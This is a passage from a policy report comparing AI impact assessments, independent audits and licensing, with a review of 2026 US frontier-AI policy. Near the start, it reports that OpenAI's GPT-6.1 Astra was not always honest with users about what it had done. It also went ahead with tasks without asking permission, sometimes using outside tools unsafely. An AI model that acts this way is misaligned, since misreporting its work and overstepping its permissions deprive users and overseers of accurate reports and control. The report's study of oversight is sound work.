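The clearest evidence against the charge that these assessments are performative came from OpenAI in September 2026. It dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over concerns that its researchers raised during internal testing, according to a Wall Street Journal report covered in CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the decision and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

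In the Journal's own story, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had become worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, so OpenAI gave up a product it had good reason to sell.

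Earlier in the year, Anthropic similarly kept its Mythos model from the public because of concerns about it, as the AI safety organisation FAR.AI notes in *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). These cases show that developers sometimes act on what they find, but they are much weaker evidence about what developers usually do. Zeff called OpenAI's decision a rare case, and companies do not publish lists of the bad findings they overrode.

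OpenAI also had some commercial reasons to act on its test results. Customers who delegate work to a model do not want it to misreport what it did, and the decision followed a summer of reports about AI systems misbehaving. The company expected its future models to be even more capable, which may have made this one easier to give up. Fewer people inside a company would support acting on a finding that a model makes some teenagers lonelier, for example. The tests that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra would not produce such a finding, because they measured how the model behaves, which is only part of an impact assessment. OpenAI also set the standard for passing the tests itself, so it could lower that standard for the next model.

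### The case for compulsory disclosure

An assessment that leaves the release unchanged can still affect what other people do. A hospital might choose a different model, a researcher might test a doubtful claim, and a regulator might ask for more, as the ICO did. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) argues that companies should plan disclosures around the decisions they are meant to inform. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which publishes recommendations on disclosure, and Allison-Hope consults for it. One of their examples is Anthropic's September 2026 report on the misuse of its models, which is meant to help governments, security teams and rival developers spot similar threats. But a hospital can do little with a test score if it doesn't know how the developer ran the test.

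The argument for requiring companies to publish assessments is that they will not publish enough otherwise. Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to improve openness on many of the most opaque topics. They found that companies that had signed the EU's Code of Practice scored slightly higher on openness, though these companies may have been more open before they signed. The Code's safety chapter and California's SB 53 already compel or encourage reporting on severe risks, but they do little to get companies to report on bias or the people who label data.

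Mandatory reporting could also make reports more guarded, since a company has more to fear from a frank document that it has to hand over. Reuel and colleagues suggest safe harbours, rules that shield companies from some of the legal consequences of disclosure. Lawmakers could also ask for more facts and fewer judgements. The energy used in training, the number of people who labelled the data and the overlap between training data and test questions are harder to slant than a rating of "medium" or "high", although a company could still misreport them if nobody had the access to check.

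The evidence so far supports the charge of conflict of interest better than the charge that the assessments are performative. Developers say little about several subjects that could embarrass them, some of their own staff say that is the reason, and outsiders often can't supply the missing information. The performative charge fits Snap's early DPIAs fairly well, but it doesn't fit OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.1 Astra at all. Nobody has yet counted how often a bad finding changes a release.

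## Licensing and independent audits compared with impact assessment

Under licensing, a developer needs an authority's approval to release a model, or in stricter versions to train one, and has to prove that the model is safe enough. Under an independent audit, the developer still decides whether to release the model, but an outsider with access to non-public evidence checks what the developer reports. Neither replaces impact assessment, because a licence application has to contain some prediction of harm and an auditor needs claims to check.

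### The case for approval before release

Malgieri and Pasquale (2023) begin *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* with the weaknesses of regulating after harm has occurred. Lawsuits take years, regulators often have far fewer resources than the companies they supervise, and companies can treat small fines as a cost of doing business. Late bans also hurt users. In early 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked Replika, a companion chatbot, and then ChatGPT. Malgieri and Pasquale think the authority was right to act, but note that many users had come to depend on these products and suffered when they lost them.

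They propose making a high-risk AI system unlawful until its provider has justified it. The provider would have to show that the system is secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable. A public authority would judge the justification, and the public could read at least a summary. Licence fees could help fund the authority, which might begin with the largest companies, such as those whose systems affect more than a million people.

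The burden of proof determines who loses when nobody knows the answer to a question. On Canada's questionnaire, a department that doesn't know an answer receives the lowest score for that question. Under licensing, the same missing answer could delay the whole system.

Malgieri and Pasquale wrote mainly about uses that the draft EU AI Act listed as high-risk, such as hiring, policing and border control. An authority can ask whether a hiring system accurately picks good clerks. But a general-purpose model has no single task to assess, and no developer could prove that all its possible uses are harmless, so the authority would first have to decide which harms the developer must rule out.

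Anderljung and colleagues' 2023 paper suggests licensing as one way to enforce safety standards, but only for severe risks to public safety. A developer would need a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, much as a drug company needs approval for a medicine. They also consider requiring a licence to develop such a model, because someone could steal it or the company could use it internally without releasing it. The developer might then have to protect the model against theft, assess its risks before training and keep a register of incidents. A licence required only for wide release would not cover a model like Anthropic's Mythos while the company keeps it from the public.

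### What the authority would have to know

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, doubt that an authority could write the standards. Crash tests work because they imitate real car accidents, but general-purpose models, which researchers call "taskless", give a regulator no typical accident to imitate. Guha and colleagues add that developers often update their models, which can change how the models behave. Requiring approval for every update would delay repairs, but if no updates need approval, the model in use may soon differ from the one the authority approved.

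Expertise is also scarce. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a summary of the same research, estimates that setting up an agency and its criteria would take months, if not years. A few companies hold the knowledge of what can go wrong, and they have an interest in the outcome. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on one proposed framework, makes a similar point about CAISI, the US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI. A requirement to pass CAISI's assessment would bind companies only as far as CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

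Guha and colleagues also worry that licensing would favour large firms, which can afford the paperwork, and would hinder outside safety research. This is a strong objection to licensing AI in general, but a weaker one to licensing only frontier models, since the Institute for Security and Technology counts only about five frontier developers and all of them are well funded. The burden would fall on companies trying to become frontier developers and on anyone who wants to publish the weights of a very capable model.

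Like the developer, the authority would also be unable to foresee every use of the model. It may know somewhat more about weapons, because a government's intelligence agencies have some idea of who is trying to build them. But it would know less about most other uses, because the developer has records of how people used its earlier models.

Supporters of licensing can reply that an authority needn't foresee everything, because it can attach conditions to its approval and withdraw it later. Drug regulation works roughly this way. The US Food and Drug Administration approves a medicine for certain illnesses, collects reports of side effects and can take the medicine off the market. The system still works even though doctors may prescribe the medicine for other illnesses. But patients get the medicine through a doctor, whereas people usually use chatbots without an intermediary.

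The reply is fairly good for a model that runs on the developer's own computers. The authority could require identity checks for customers who want help with dangerous biology, monthly reports on use, and a small first group of customers. It would then learn about new uses as they appeared. But it may hesitate to withdraw approval because, as Malgieri and Pasquale point out in the Italian cases, taking away a product that millions of people rely on also does harm. The reply mostly fails for a model with published weights, because withdrawing approval does not affect copies that people have already downloaded.

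### What an auditor would check

Stanford HAI is more hopeful about audits under government oversight, which could verify companies' claims without the government having to expand its own capacity much. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed design. Its contributors include people from 27 organisations, several of which already test models for developers and would presumably gain from a larger market for audits.

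In this design, an auditor verifies the company's claims about safety and security, and compares the company's systems and practices with the company's own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audit covers deliberate misuse, unintended AI behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI or help with self-harm. Because it includes social harms, its scope is wider than the compulsory risks in the EU's Code of Practice.

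The auditor looks at the whole company as well as its models, because a model that passes every test can still do damage if the company secures it poorly or gives it too much freedom when using it internally. The auditor may therefore need to interview staff and see the model's internals, training processes, records of how the company allocates computing power, and minutes of safety decisions. To protect trade secrets, a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

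Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much confidence they justify, on a scale of AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

- AAL-1 matches the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can speak mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the starting point for all frontier AI.
- AAL-2 gives auditors more non-public information and covers risks across the company. It is the near-term goal for the leading developers.
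- AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. Only at AAL-4 could an auditor rule out that the company had deceived it about something important.

An audit today can catch mistakes, wishful thinking and some concealment, but it can't rule out determined fraud. Its findings also go out of date, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and want the finding to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. Auditors would review slow-changing matters such as governance periodically, return after a major release or incident, and use automated monitoring for whatever changes daily.

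### Who sets the standard and who pays

An auditor who checks a company only against its own policy will pass a company with a lax policy. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that has supervised the auditors of US public companies since the Enron scandal. The non-profit would need government approval for its standards and could bar auditors who do poor work.

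Others would leave more to competition. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI, called for "a competitive market of independent verifiers" in a statement on Capitol Releases. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that the government should license private verifiers because nobody yet knows how much testing is enough, and a paid profession would work that out faster. However, the Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, with so few frontier developers, government assessments could be quicker and more independent than those from an industry of assessors built from scratch. Competition also creates a risk that developers will choose lenient verifiers if they are free to pick their own.

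That danger is greater when the company being audited pays the auditor. Good evidence for this comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, found that these auditors routinely reported readings just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some of the factories, they then assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat a sample of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

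A central fund would be easy to run for a handful of AI developers. Assigning auditors at random would be harder, because few organisations are qualified to do the work. A judgement about a company's safety culture is also harder to repeat than a measurement of smoke. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they check. In the meantime, they recommend that auditors disclose financial ties and observe a waiting period before moving to or from a job at a developer.

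### Where US policy stands

No US federal law requires a developer to get a model approved or to hire an auditor. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". The order expressly disclaims any authority to create licensing, preclearance or permitting requirements for AI models, according to the law firm Alston & Bird's *New executive order promotes AI innovation while strengthening cybersecurity defenses*. It calls for developers to voluntarily share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before other partners get access, according to the law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*.

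The news outlet Transformer, in "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026), nevertheless describes the arrangement as approval in practice. Both accounts can be right, since a company may prefer to wait for officials' consent even if no law requires it to. But informal approval lacks much of what makes licensing attractive, because no statute sets a standard for the company to meet or requires a public justification.

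The administration has also taken up audits through a voluntary accord. Trump signed it on 29 September with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk, whose xAI is now part of SpaceX. It is titled the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Each company promised internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess whether they work, and a board committee to read the auditor's reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord leaves open whether these steps will later become law.

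On 3 December, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on deadlines for their accord. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026), quoting the news site Semafor, calls the accord nonbinding. The companies are to hire auditors by 31 December, and the dates for control standards and board reviews fall in January (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). The companies are thus due to hire auditors before they settle the standards for the controls those auditors are supposed to check.

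Illinois has gone further than the federal government. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups its law, SB 315, with those of California and New York, which all rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. The law firm Morrison Foerster's "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (July 2026) notes that SB 315 is also the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

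Licensing proposals have returned to Congress after a quiet period. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI once openly argued for licensing powerful models, and that a consensus later formed around published safety frameworks. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed keeping advanced systems off the market until they met safety criteria under a Department of Energy programme, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). By December 2026 there were three newer proposals, none of which had become law. Transformer reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

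The FRONTIER Act relies most on audits. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the July version would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that depend on the developer's size. Transformer reports that a revised version from Representative Lori Trahan sets no binding federal safety standards. Auditors would therefore presumably judge companies largely by their own frameworks.

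The SAFE AI Act is still an outline. Its three sponsors promise civil penalties, outside checks on companies' work and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Transformer adds that government evaluators would work inside the companies.

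Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to licensing. He announced it on 3 December in a release republished by Targeted News Service. Transformer reports that the bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, from September, Schiff (2026) had praised the milder idea of independent monitors inside AI companies and wanted the law to require them.

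An emergency power to stop a model is much weaker than a duty to seek approval, because if officials are slow or understaffed, the company can release the model without waiting for them. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were discussing a power to block releases in September, with companies able to challenge the decision in court. The negotiators had not agreed on how strong the power should be.

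Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, wrote to the Senate's leaders that month. They asked for binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to pass stricter laws. They did not ask for licensing, which suggests that even groups very worried about AI care more about who makes the rules than about a formal approval step.

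### One model under all three

The earlier toxin example, which uses invented numbers, shows the differences. In its impact assessment, the company estimates that the model would add 0.6 expected deaths a year. This is below the company's limit of one, so it releases the model. The estimate assumes a 2% chance of an attempt each year, a rise of 3 percentage points in the chance that an attempt succeeds, and 1,000 deaths from a successful attack.

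Now suppose an auditor reads the trial records and notices that the company ended every session after an hour. With a full week, participants gain 6 points:

added risk = 0.02 × 0.06 × 1,000 = 1.2 expected deaths a year

The model exceeds the company's own limit. The auditor tells the board, which can order safeguards, delay the release or go ahead anyway. The auditor can say little about the 2%, because the company's files contain little information about terrorists.

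A licensing authority with the same limit would start from the corrected gain of 6 points. Since the developer can't prove that the chance of an attempt is 2%, the authority would assume 5%, which gives 3 expected deaths a year. It would refuse approval until safeguards cut the gain to 2 points, and it would forbid the developer to publish the weights. The authority doesn't know the true chance of an attempt either. It has only made the developer, rather than the public, bear the burden of the uncertainty. If the true chance is 1%, it has demanded far more than the limit required.

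Suppose that six months after release, another company uses the model to build a companion app for lonely teenagers, which nobody had predicted. The developer's impact assessment would cover the app only if the developer revised the assessment. An auditor following Brundage and colleagues' design, which covers social harms, would probably examine the app in the next review. The licensing authority could add a condition to the license if the law covers harms other than catastrophes.

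| | Impact assessment | Independent audit | Licensing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who judges | The developer | An outsider judges the evidence; the developer decides on release | A public authority |
| Against what standard | Often limits that the developer chose | The developer's policies, the law and industry practice | Criteria that the authority or legislature sets |
| What follows from failure | The developer decides, unless a law attaches a penalty | A critical report to the board, and sometimes to regulators or the public | No release, or release only with safeguards |
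| Who bears the cost of missing knowledge | Mostly the public | Mostly the public, though the auditor can point out the gap | Mostly the developer |
| How new uses are handled | The developer revises its assessment, if it notices them | The auditor reviews them after a major change or at the next audit | The authority adds conditions or withdraws approval, but cannot recall published weights |
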